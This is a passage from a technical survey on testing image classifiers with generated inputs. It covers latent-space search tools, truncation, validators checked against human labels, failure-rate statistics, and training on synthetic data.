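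HyNeA therefore controls the model's output. If a face has glasses and the target answer is "no glasses", the program can succeed by misleading the classifier or by erasing the glasses, in which case the classifier is right. Only the pixel term discourages erasure, and it does so weakly for thin frames because they take up few pixels.

HyNeA changed the answer every time in experiments with three ImageNet classifiers, a classifier of facial attributes and an object detector for driving scenes. On the faces, 11% of the classifier's answers about other attributes changed as well. This is an ambiguous measure of leakage because it comes from the classifier under test. An edit aimed at glasses may also have changed the person's smile, or the classifier may have misclassified a smile that stayed the same.

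People judged that the ImageNet pictures had kept their label in 78.7% of cases for HyNeA and 28.7% for Mimicry, which ran with HyNeA's objectives in this comparison. The difference is large, but the study used only 20 pictures from each tool and 20 usable sets of responses. Nobody rated the faces or the driving scenes, so the perfect success rate there may include pictures whose right answer had changed.

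HyNeA also needs access to the model's gradients, whereas Mimicry needs only its outputs. But HyNeA ran the ImageNet classifiers only about 17 to 25 times per picture, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry. It saved much less time, because each of its steps has to go back through the whole diffusion process. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry. On faces, HyNeA was slower, taking 221 seconds compared with Mimicry's 52.

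### Searching when the feature is unknown

Often the tester doesn't know which feature causes trouble and is testing to find out. SINVAD searches for failures without naming any feature. According to Weißl and colleagues, the tool encodes a real image with a VAE and makes copies of the latent vector, adding a little random noise to each. It decodes the copies, runs the model on them and keeps those that come closest to the goal, which can be a wrong answer or unusual activity inside the network. To make the next generation, it takes each coordinate at random from one of two surviving vectors and adds fresh noise, then repeats the cycle.

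SINVAD reduces the noise when its search stops making progress, which makes sense near a good solution but doesn't help far from one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the noise shrank until the search ended early, and most of the resulting images were blurred copies of their seeds.

Maryam and colleagues use a similar search with the opposite rule, keeping variants with lower scores. They score each image by the same margin as DeepJanus, the expected class's confidence minus its nearest rival's. If the expected class has a confidence of 0.70 and its nearest rival 0.20, the score is 0.50. A variant that changes these confidences to 0.55 and 0.35 lowers the score to 0.20, so the search keeps it. If the best score stays the same from one round to the next, the program doubles the size of the random changes. It also limits every latent coordinate to the range found in ordinary samples from the generator,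 so that the larger changes don't move it too far.

A search of this kind finds images that the model misreads but doesn't explain why. To get closer to an explanation, the tester can reuse the formula for a latent direction, subtracting the average vector of the correctly read images from that of the misread ones. The result points from success towards failure, and decoding a few steps along it shows what changes. Le Coz and co-authors, in *Leveraging Generative Models to Characterize the Failure Conditions of Image Classifiers*, likewise express failure conditions as directions in latent space along which a classifier's performance drops sharply. They demonstrate this with a StyleGAN2 on MNIST digits, to which they added noise and blur.

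Entanglement is less of a drawback here, because corner cases often combine features. A direction that makes sevens both thicker and more slanted may be what the tester wants. But moving far enough in any direction produces unreadable images, so people still have to check that the digits are readable where the errors begin. If slant seems to cause the errors in the decoded series, the tester can slant real sevens directly and see whether the same errors appear.

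### Trading variety for validity with truncation

Whatever the method of steering, a tester can make a StyleGAN's images more typical by pulling the latent vectors towards their average. This is called truncation. If $m$ is the mean latent vector and $t$ is a number between 0 and 1, the new vector is

$$w'=m+t\,(w-m).$$

If a coordinate has a mean of 2 and a value of 7, its new value at $t=0.6$ is $2+0.6\times5=5$. At $t=1$, nothing changes, and at $t=0$ every image would come from the same average vector. The distance between any two vectors is multiplied by $t$, because $w'_1-w'_2=t\,(w_1-w_2)$.

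A straight line between two random vectors also passes closer to the centre, which usually spoils the images. Truncation avoids this because it acts on $w$ rather than on the random vector $z$. The network that produces $w$ can arrange its vectors differently from normal noise, so the average of many $w$ vectors can still give a good picture.

Truncation is a problem for testers because it removes corner cases first. Suppose stroke thickness varies along one direction of $w$ and is normally distributed. Without truncation, about one digit in 740 is more than three standard deviations thicker than average. At $t=0.6$, a digit that thick must come from a vector that was at least five standard deviations above average before truncation, since $5\times0.6=3$. This happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

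Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects both the validity and the diversity of generated images. They truncated the latent vectors of the seed and a rival class by the same amount, mixed selected layers as Mimicry does, and looked for the smallest mixture that changed the classifier's prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 images with changed predictions, and two assessors judged whether each was still a valid example of the seed's class. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between the images judged valid.

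| Setting, MNIST | Accepted by the assessors | Diversity | Seeds tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 504 |
| $t=0.9$ | 12 of 25 | 0.224 | 518 |
| $t=0.8$ | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 461 |
| $t=0.7$ | 14 of 25 | 0.190 | 549 |
| $t=0.6$ | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 455 |
| $t=0.5$ | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 448 |
| Adaptive | 15 of 25 | 0.252 | 161 |

On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 at $t=0.6$, while diversity fell by about a fifth. If truncation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, and this figure overstates the evidence because 0.6 was the best of several settings. The data support the claim that some truncation helps on MNIST, but 25 images per setting are too few to show that 0.6 is better than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number of accepted images rose from 13 to 17. On FashionMNIST, the assessors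 accepted 23 of 25 without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

The assessors judged whether each image was an example of the seed's class, which is a stricter test than validity alone. An accepted image is therefore close to what a tester means by a usable failure. But the assessors knew which class to look for, and someone looking for a 5 may see one where an uninformed person would not.

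The adaptive method lowers $t$ separately for each seed, and only until the image passes an automatic screen. It needed far fewer seeds and kept the diversity high. Merabishvili and colleagues report that its "fault rate" was 9.3%, compared with 4.4% at $t=0.6$. They define fault detection as the share of accepted images that the model gets wrong, but these percentages are the accepted images divided by the seeds tried (15 of 161 and 20 of 455). A higher percentage therefore means that the search needed fewer seeds for each accepted image, not that the model made more mistakes. The adaptive method didn't save the assessors any work, since they rejected 10 of its 25 images and only 5 of the 25 at $t=0.6$.

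Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation alone, lowering $t$ step by step until the model's answer changed. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 19 of 25 of these images. In one example, the assessors did not consider the untruncated image a valid digit, although the model gave the expected answer. At $t=0.55$, the image had become a valid digit, but the model got it wrong. Such cases are worth looking for because they show the model failing on a more typical image than the one it got right.

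### Choosing the generator

How much a tester can achieve by steering depends on what the generator can produce. Maryam and colleagues ran their search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model in turn, starting with 100 seeds from each. They discarded seeds that the classifier already misclassified. Two of 364 human assessors examined each failure, and an image counted as valid only if both agreed. The table gives the number of valid failures that kept their label, out of all the failures found, for the larger of two initial step sizes.

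| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on the more varied photographs and the fewest on digits. On CIFAR-10, 43% of its failures were usable, compared with 7% for the GAN and 10% for the VAE. A high percentage of the VAE's failures on teddy bears were usable, but there were only 14 failures because the classifier misclassified most of the VAE's seeds.

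The result is weaker evidence about the three kinds of generator than it seems. For the diffusion model, Maryam and colleagues adapted a version of Stable Diffusion, already trained on a vast range of pictures, to each dataset. For CIFAR-10, they trained the GAN and the VAE on that dataset alone. Earlier training may therefore explain much of the diffusion model's advantage, and perhaps also its weakness on digits, which look nothing like most of the pictures it was first trained on.

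Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity or label preservation. That holds for the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, where the share of usable inputs rose from 29 of 78 to 37 of 87. But on SVHN it fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95, so a tester should try both step sizes on a small sample first.

The choice of generator may depend on computing time and the cost of having people check the images. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model took about 1,900 milliseconds per image, whereas the GAN and the VAE each took less than 3. The search generated 25 images per round and needed about 14 rounds to find a failure with the diffusion model and 26 with the GAN. People had to look at about 14 of the GAN's failures to find a usable one, but at only two or three of the diffusion model's. Generating the images for one usable failure therefore took about 26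 minutes with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN. The diffusion model may still be cheaper if the tester has to pay people to check every image.

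## Checking the inputs and comparing the two routes

People's time is often the most expensive part of a test, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need less of it. The tester first decodes the unchanged seed, then runs an automatic validator, and then has people label a sample of the remaining inputs without telling them the expected answer. A wrong answer from the model counts as a usable failure only if its input passes these checks. For the most important failures, the tester also looks for a real example of the same kind.

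### Decoding the unchanged seed

Suppose a tester has 200 real sevens, and the model classifies 198 of them correctly. When the tester encodes and decodes the same sevens without changing their latent vectors, the model classifies only 190 of those 198 correctly. The generator alone caused the eight new errors, so the tester should leave those eight sevens out of the slant test and report them separately. If people can still read the decoded copies, the model does have a weakness, but it is a weakness to the generator's blur rather than to slant.

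*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) applies this control throughout a test of vision-language models. The tool changes a picture, its accompanying text, or both. Even when it changes only the text, it gives the model the decoded picture instead of the original, so all versions contain the same reconstruction errors. The test includes a seed only if decoding leaves the correct answer unchanged and the model still gives that answer. Depending on the model and task, 61% to 84% of seeds qualified. The rest include seeds the model would have got wrong even without decoding, so these figures don't measure the damage done by the decoder.

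The same control helps with combined changes. VLTest attributes a failure to the combination only if the model answers correctly with the decoded seed, with the new picture alone and with the new text alone, but fails when both change. A tester can apply the same test to slant and thickness.

Decoding the seed shows the generator's errors only at the starting point, and these errors may grow with distance. A tester can check for this by taking steps of the same length in directions that don't change the slant. If the model's errors increase just as quickly there, slant is probably not the cause.

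### Turning a reconstruction into a verdict

Two well-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, rely on the fact that a VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. Both train a VAE on the same data as the model under test, pass each synthetic image through the VAE and compare the reconstruction with the original. They differ in how they set the threshold for rejecting an image.

DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each pixel instead of a single value. If the pixels follow normal distributions, the log-probability of the input's actual pixel values $x_i$ is

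$$R=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2)\right].$$

Large errors lower $R$, but they matter less where the decoder was uncertain. DAIV rejects an image if $R$ is below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset with images of the same size and entirely different contents. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used the clothes in FashionMNIST. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

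$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall is the share of digits that are accepted. If a threshold accepts 980 of 1,000 digits and 40 of 1,000 clothes, precision is 0.961, recall is 0.98 and $F$ is 0.97. The best threshold reached an $F$ of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for house numbers, where the non-digit images were small photographs from CIFAR-10.

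These scores show that DAIV can distinguish digits from shirts. Testers need it to distinguish readable digits from unreadable ones, which is harder because a smeared seven looks much more like a digit than a shirt does.

SelfOracle doesn't need a second dataset. As Riccio and Tonella explain, it fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester decides what share of real images SelfOracle may wrongly reject, and the curve gives the matching error cutoff. For example, if the errors have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the cutoff is 50 for a 1% share and 80 for a 0.01% share. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%. At that setting SelfOracle hardly ever rejects a real image, but in this example it would accept synthetic images with up to four times the average training error.

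Neither validator checks the label, so a clean 6 made from a 5 passes both.

### Invalid inputs and coverage scores

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring paths through ordinary programs. Across four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers, DAIV rejected an average of 42% of the tests, including every test from DeepConcolic.

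These tools are designed to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. Rejected inputs can raise this score. In a network with 52 neurons, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests activated 36, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 rejected tests raised the number to 42 and the coverage to 0.808. In conventional software, invalid inputs mostly exercise the code that checks for them, but a neural network has no separate part that does this checking.

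Across four coverage measures, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure overstates the effect because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not cover less.

An input that DAIV rejects may still be readable. DAIV rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the digit classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, DAIV rejected all of DLFuzz's digits for all four classifiers. Yet DLFuzz adds only faint noise, and the people in Riccio and Tonella's study could read almost all of its digits. The 42% is therefore better evidence that inputs left the data manifold than that nobody could label them. The warning about coverage still holds, because a score that rises with background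 noise is a poor measure of how thoroughly the tests cover a task.

Dola and colleagues also made the validator part of the search by adding the VAE's reconstruction probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises. On MNIST, this gave 5.6 times as many accepted tests. Over both datasets, the average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and checked the results, so people would have to label the images to confirm that more of them were readable.

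### Validators that ask a person or another model

SmartInside AI, a company that looks for faults in power-grid equipment, wanted to know how well its system would work in Canadian winters. It added snow to photographs from South Korea, but in some of them the snow hid the equipment or looked absurd. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a validator for such images. HiL-TV computes 13 measures comparing each altered image with the original, including VIF and a VAE's reconstruction error, and trains a simple classifier on them. It accepts the classifier's label if the confidence is high enough. When only uncertain images remain, a person labels a random batch of them, and HiL-TV retrains the classifier and tries again.

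HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy on the company's images and a public set. Ghobari and colleagues report that using all 13 measures raised accuracy by 4.6% over VIF alone and by 15% over the VAE error alone. Asking people about uncertain images added another 7.5%. The method takes a lot of labelling, since the comparison with the single measures started with labels for at least a quarter of the images. It also needs an original image to compare against, so it suits edited or encoded seeds but not images generated from random vectors.

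DAIV and SelfOracle don't check whether altering an input has changed its right answer, but a vision-language model can. In VLTest, the vision-language model is first given the seed, its right answer and the altered input, but not the output of the model under test, and judges whether the answer still holds. In a separate step, it is given that output and judges whether the output is correct.

VLTest found 148,314 apparent failures, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of them. In 14.8%, the right answer had changed. In 2.1%, the judge found the case invalid or couldn't decide, and in 1.4% the model had given a correct answer that was missing from the reference list. Almost one in five apparent failures was therefore doubtful or false, even though filters had already removed many unsuitable inputs. People who labelled samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of them.

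How far a tester can trust a judge depends on which one it is. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studies errors in generated pictures, compares four vision-language judges with human labels on 2,400 cases. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The four judges scored between 0.47 and 0.81. The correction for chance matters when most inputs are valid, because two judges who each accept 90% of images at random will agree 82% of the time. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Select Trustworthy Super-Resolution Samples Generated by Diffusion Models* (2025), BLIP, an older vision-language model, struggled to pick out the best images on its own. A tester should therefore check a judge against people on a sample first. It also helps to choose one unrelated to the model under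 test, as Duan and colleagues did, since related models may make the same mistakes.

### Having people label a sample

The people who label the images shouldn't know the seed's class or the model's answer. For each image, they choose a digit, "not a digit" or "unsure", so they don't have to guess. Weissl and colleagues report the share of "unsure" answers separately as an ambiguity score. The tester should mix in unaltered seeds to find out how often people misread ordinary images, and a few obvious images to catch people who aren't paying attention.

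In the VLTest study, two people labelled each input independently and a third settled disagreements. They chose the correct label before seeing the model's output. Untrained people can label digits, but unfamiliar images may require preparation. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), two annotators looked at 128 real images from each dataset before marking structural faults in generated ones.

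Simple labels can be cheap. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a cost of about €124 for 2,976 assessments by paid workers, or roughly four cents each. The workers drew boxes around the objects named in a prompt. They could also reject a task and say whether the picture or the prompt was unclear, so the tester can tell which one to fix.

Asking people whether an image looks real is a different test. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) describes a test in which 11 experts saw pairs of microscope images, one real and one generated, and tried to pick the real one. It notes that a result close to chance shows only that the test detected no difference. To claim that the images are practically indistinguishable, the researchers required evidence that the experts' true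 accuracy was below a preset limit of 60%. For example, 27 right answers in 50 trials would not be enough, because the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%.

### Five tools, judged by people

Riccio and Tonella compared the two routes with the help of 220 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus edit images directly, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generator. Each tool made 100 misclassified images from MNIST 5s, 100 from SVHN 5s and 20 from ImageNet pizzas, except DeepJanus, which made no pizza images because it had no suitable way to represent them.

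Two people examined each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image wasn't a digit. For ImageNet, they said whether the image showed a pizza, an object of the class that the model had predicted, another real object or no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of images that people judged valid. The second is the share of those valid images that kept their label. Since the model had misclassified every image, the product of the two numbers estimates the share of reported failures that were usable.

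| Tool | MNIST | SVHN house numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (direct) | 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.75 | 0.77 × 0.79 = 0.61 | 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.85 |
| DLFuzz (direct) | 1.00 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 | 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| DeepJanus (direct, outlines) | 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93 | 0.61 × 0.09 = 0.05 | – |
| Sinvad (latent) | 1.00 × 0.58 = 0.58 | 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.08 | 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50 |
| Feature Perturbations (latent) | 0.99 × 0.54 = 0.53 | 0.81 × 0.46 = 0.37 | 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.00 |

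Inputs from a latent space often fail by changing class while still looking real. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those were still 5s, so only about one reported failure in twelve was usable. On MNIST, almost all the images from both latent tools were readable, yet nearly half had become other digits. This makes sense because the generator has learned to draw digits, so moving a latent vector away from the 5s tends to produce a different digit instead of a damaged 5. DeepXplore's digits more often failed by becoming unreadable, since its lighting changes turned some almost completely white or black.

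Direct editing doesn't always preserve the label either. DeepJanus preserved it in only 9% of its valid house numbers, after reducing the photographs to black-and-white outlines. DLFuzz's 50% rate is harder to explain, because faint noise shouldn't turn a 5 into another digit. House-number images are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people might misread the originals too. The study doesn't report having people label the originals, which would have shown whether they did.

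On ImageNet, Feature Perturbations had a perfect score, so working inside a generator need not change an image's class. Sinvad scored lower with the same generator, BigGAN, so the choice of generator can't explain the difference. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. The evidence is thin, however, because the two people agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images, and a perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a true share as low as 86%. Seeing the word "pizza" among the options may also have helped people recognise one.

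### How well the validators matched people

Riccio and Tonella also ran DAIV and SelfOracle on these images. Averaged over the tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

In the study, people judged 95 images invalid and 819 valid. DAIV rejected 40 of the invalid images and 216 of the valid ones, while SelfOracle rejected 29 of the invalid images and 107 of the valid ones. All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle rejected were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, whether or not people could read them.

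Both validators did worst on DeepXplore's digits. They accepted all 18 images that people found invalid, while DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. This is probably because a VAE can reconstruct an almost blank image more easily than a readable digit on an unusual grey background. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including patchworks of unrelated parts. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to reproduce edges and textures, so it can reconstruct almost any picture.

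A tester should try a validator on a few dozen labelled images from the same tool before using it to reject inputs. Newer validators may do better, but Duan and colleagues note that DeepNaqqal, which is trained to match human judgements, still predicts only whether an input is valid, not its label.

### How far the comparison reaches

The study used one seed class per dataset, and other digits may keep their labels more or less often than 5s. With 20 to 100 images per tool, small differences in the table mean little. The generators are also older than the diffusion model that did well on varied photographs in Maryam and colleagues' comparison.

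Dropping the disputed images raises every tool's share of usable images. On house numbers, the two people disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of each tool's images. If these count as unusable, DeepXplore's share falls from 61% to about 41%, DLFuzz's from 48% to 35% and Sinvad's from 8% to 6%, but the tools stay in the same order.

The pixel-editing tools are also narrower in scope, since they test the model only around existing images. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the routes by generating new images, keeping the valid ones and using them as seeds for small pixel edits.

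### Reporting the failures

The shares in the table cover failures that a tool has already found. To report how often a model fails, the tester also needs to know how many valid inputs the model answered correctly, so people have to label some of the correctly answered inputs too. Suppose a tester generates 300 thick, slanted sevens at random within chosen limits and has people label all of them. The labelers judge that 250 are still sevens, and the model misreads 20 of these. The tester excludes the other 50, whatever the model answered, so the failure rate is 20 out of 250, or 8%.

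The tester should report this rate with an interval. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ valid inputs, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 5.2% to 12.0%.

This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but variants of the same seed often succeed or fail together. If the 250 sevens came from ten seeds with 25 variants each, and results for variants of the same seed had a correlation of 0.3, they would give only as much information as $250/(1+24\times0.3)\approx30$ independent inputs. The interval would widen to about 2.5% to 23%. Duan and colleagues avoid this mistake when they compare methods by resampling whole source images along with all their variants. For a tester with a fixed budget, adding seeds usually gives more information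 than adding variants of the same ones.

If the model makes no mistakes on $n$ valid inputs, its true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 valid inputs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate for this kind of input is below about 1%. Only valid inputs count here as well. If 300 generated images include only 180 valid ones, the bound is 1.7%. To get it down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 valid inputs.

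### From a search to ordinary use

Neither calculation works for inputs from a search, because a search selects inputs that make the model fail. In the LATTE experiments, Duan and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was 99.04% accurate on ordinary test images. They got between 322 and 2,982 changed answers from it, depending on the search tool. Larger steps in latent space produced more changed answers.

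It makes more sense to report a search's result as the number of usable failures for a stated effort. For example, per 1,000 runs of the model, VLTest found 91 to 197 failures that it could attribute to combined changes. These figures show how easily the tool finds failures, but a user who asks the model 1,000 ordinary questions shouldn't expect as many.

The failure rate in use depends on how common each kind of input is. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of real inputs and the model fails on a share $r_k$ of them, the overall rate is

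$$\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Suppose 20 in 10,000 real digits are thick, slanted sevens, and the model fails on 8% of them. They then cause 1.6 errors per 10,000 digits. The tester can estimate the failure rate $r_k$ from random synthetic inputs of that kind, provided they resemble the real ones, but has to get the share $w_k$ from real data.

Real examples can also show whether a synthetic failure occurs on real data. The tester can measure slant and stroke thickness in a collection of real sevens and run the model on those closest to the failing image. If the model fails on 30% of the synthetic sevens but reads ten similar real ones correctly, there is reason to doubt that the 30% rate applies to real sevens, because if it did, the model would read all ten correctly only 2.8% of the time. If the model misreads a real seven, the generator can't have caused that error. When the collection contains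 no similar sevens, the tester can ask people to write some, but such sevens may also be very rare in use. Finding none among 10,000 randomly collected real digits puts their share below about 0.03%, by the same rule of $3/n$.

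## Training on the generated inputs

Once people have confirmed that a model misreads thick, slanted sevens, its developers will want to repair it by adding the confirmed failures to the training set and retraining. Developers also use generated inputs before anyone has tested the model. In augmentation, they add artificial examples to make the training data larger and more varied. In adversarial training, the program searches at every step for the change to each example that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed examples. This produces millions of inputs, too many for people to check every label as they can in a small repair set, so the search must be limited to changes that leave each label correct.

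### Augmentation in data space and in feature space

If developers know which changes keep the label, such as slightly warping a digit, the older evidence favours making those changes in data space. *Understanding Data Augmentation for Classification* (Wong, Gatt and co-authors, 2016) reached this conclusion by comparing warped MNIST digits with examples interpolated between feature vectors.

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, wanted a method that also works where nobody knows such changes, for example with readings from motion-tracking gloves. They trained an autoencoder, encoded each example as a vector $c_j$ and picked a neighbour $c_k$ from the same class. Interpolation takes the midpoint between the two, while extrapolation moves away from the neighbour:

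$$c'_{\text{in}}=c_j+\tfrac12(c_k-c_j),\qquad c'_{\text{ex}}=c_j+\tfrac12(c_j-c_k).$$

If one coordinate measured a digit's slant, with 20 degrees for the example and 10 for its neighbour, interpolation would give 15 degrees and extrapolation 25. Only extrapolation can produce a digit more slanted than both.

On spoken Arabic digits, a classifier trained on these vectors had a test error of 1.36% without extra data, 0.74% with extrapolated vectors and 1.57% with interpolated ones. DeVries and Taylor suspect that interpolation tightens the class boundaries, making the classifier overconfident and the boundary too smooth. In toy problems with simple boundaries, interpolation helped and extrapolation hurt performance.

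These classifiers took only vectors as input, whereas a tester's inputs are decoded images. DeVries and Taylor also decoded extrapolated vectors for CIFAR-10 and added the images to the training set. They did this once with the original images unchanged and once with the originals passed through the autoencoder. The table gives the test errors.

| Training images | Real originals | Reconstructed originals |
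|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 11.28% | 18.54% |
| Cropped, plus decoded extrapolations | 13.90% | 17.69% |
| Shifted and mirrored | 7.33% | 13.60% |
| Shifted and mirrored, plus decoded extrapolations | 8.80% | 12.00% |

Adding the decoded images to a training set of real originals made the network less accurate. They improved accuracy when the originals were also reconstructed, but from a much worse starting point. DeVries and Taylor attribute this to the detail lost in encoding and decoding. A developer who adds decoded sevens to a training set should therefore expect the network to learn features of the decoder's output as well as features of the digit.

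Manifold Mixup (Verma, Lamb et al., 2019) applies mixup's averaging to the activations of a randomly chosen hidden layer and averages the labels in the same proportions. It uses no decoder and produces no images, so it is useful for training but can't supply test inputs.

### A bound on the distortion

Generators have improved a great deal since 2017, but their output still differs from real data. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, derived a limit on how much this difference can matter. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from a generator and the rest is real. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $f$ on real data and $R_\alpha(f)$ its expected loss on the mixture. Then

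$$|R_\alpha(f)-R(f)|\le\alpha L\sum_y\pi_y\varepsilon_y.$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$, and $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The generator's error $\varepsilon_y$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the generated examples of a class would have to move to match the real ones. In the proof, the real part of the mixture cancels out, leaving $\alpha$ times the difference between the loss on generated data and on real data. Moving each generated example to a real counterpart changes its loss by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

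If ten digits are equally common and a generator's error is 0.5 for sevens and 0.1 for each of the other nine, the weighted average error is 0.14. With a generated share of $\alpha=0.25$ and $L=2$, the distortion is at most $0.25\times2\times0.14=0.07$. If the classifier's average loss on the mixture is 0.20, its average loss on real digits is between 0.13 and 0.27. Raising the generated share to 0.5 doubles the maximum distortion.

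In practice, the bound's main weakness is that $L$ can be large. Faint noise can turn an ordinary neural network's confident right answer into a confident wrong one, so its loss can rise steeply over a tiny distance. With $L=10$ instead of 2, the bound in the example is 0.35, which exceeds the loss. The formula also assumes that the generated data have the same class shares as the real data, although people often use augmentation to add examples of rare classes. Finally, the bound includes deliberate differences in the error. For example, a repair may need a generator that produces only thick, slanted sevens, even though its output is far from the distribution of real sevens.

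A second theorem covers a classifier trained on the mixture. Its proof applies the first bound twice, to the trained classifier and to the best possible one, but the theorem includes the resulting term only once. It should contain $2\alpha L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the class errors.

Abeykoon and colleagues also compared two GANs on tabular data. On records of credit-card customers, the second GAN's output was much closer to the real data (a Wasserstein distance of 3,715, against 27,408 for the first), yet classifiers trained with either did about equally well. On forest data with seven types of tree cover, both GANs lowered the average F-measure, from 0.773 without augmentation to 0.755 and 0.741 at best, and the more faithful GAN did worse. SMOTE, which interpolates directly between neighbouring examples of a rare class in data space, did best. It raised the share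 of aspen plots that the classifier recognised from 37% to 64%, while neither GAN changed it noticeably.

The researchers report no statistically significant difference between the GANs. With only three runs per GAN, the smallest p-value their test could give is 0.25, so no difference could have reached significance. The results still show that a lower distance doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

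Language models trained only on the output of earlier models gradually lose diversity and misrepresent the tails of the original distribution, according to the review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026). Corner cases lie in those tails, so developers who retrain a generator should go back to real examples.

### The largest loss within an allowed set

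Suppose a seven has three permitted variants, on which the model's losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.3. Augmentation picks variants at random, so on average it trains on a loss of 0.9. Adversarial training picks the variant with the loss of 2.3. Written out for a network with weights $\theta$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the example $x$. The label $y$ stays the same throughout, so every member of the set should still belong to that class.

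There are two common choices for the set. One is a small ball around $x$ in data space, and the other contains the images decoded from a small ball around its latent vector $z$:

$$S_{\text{data}}(x)=\{x':\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},\qquad S_{\text{latent}}(x)=\{G(z'):\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\eta\}.$$

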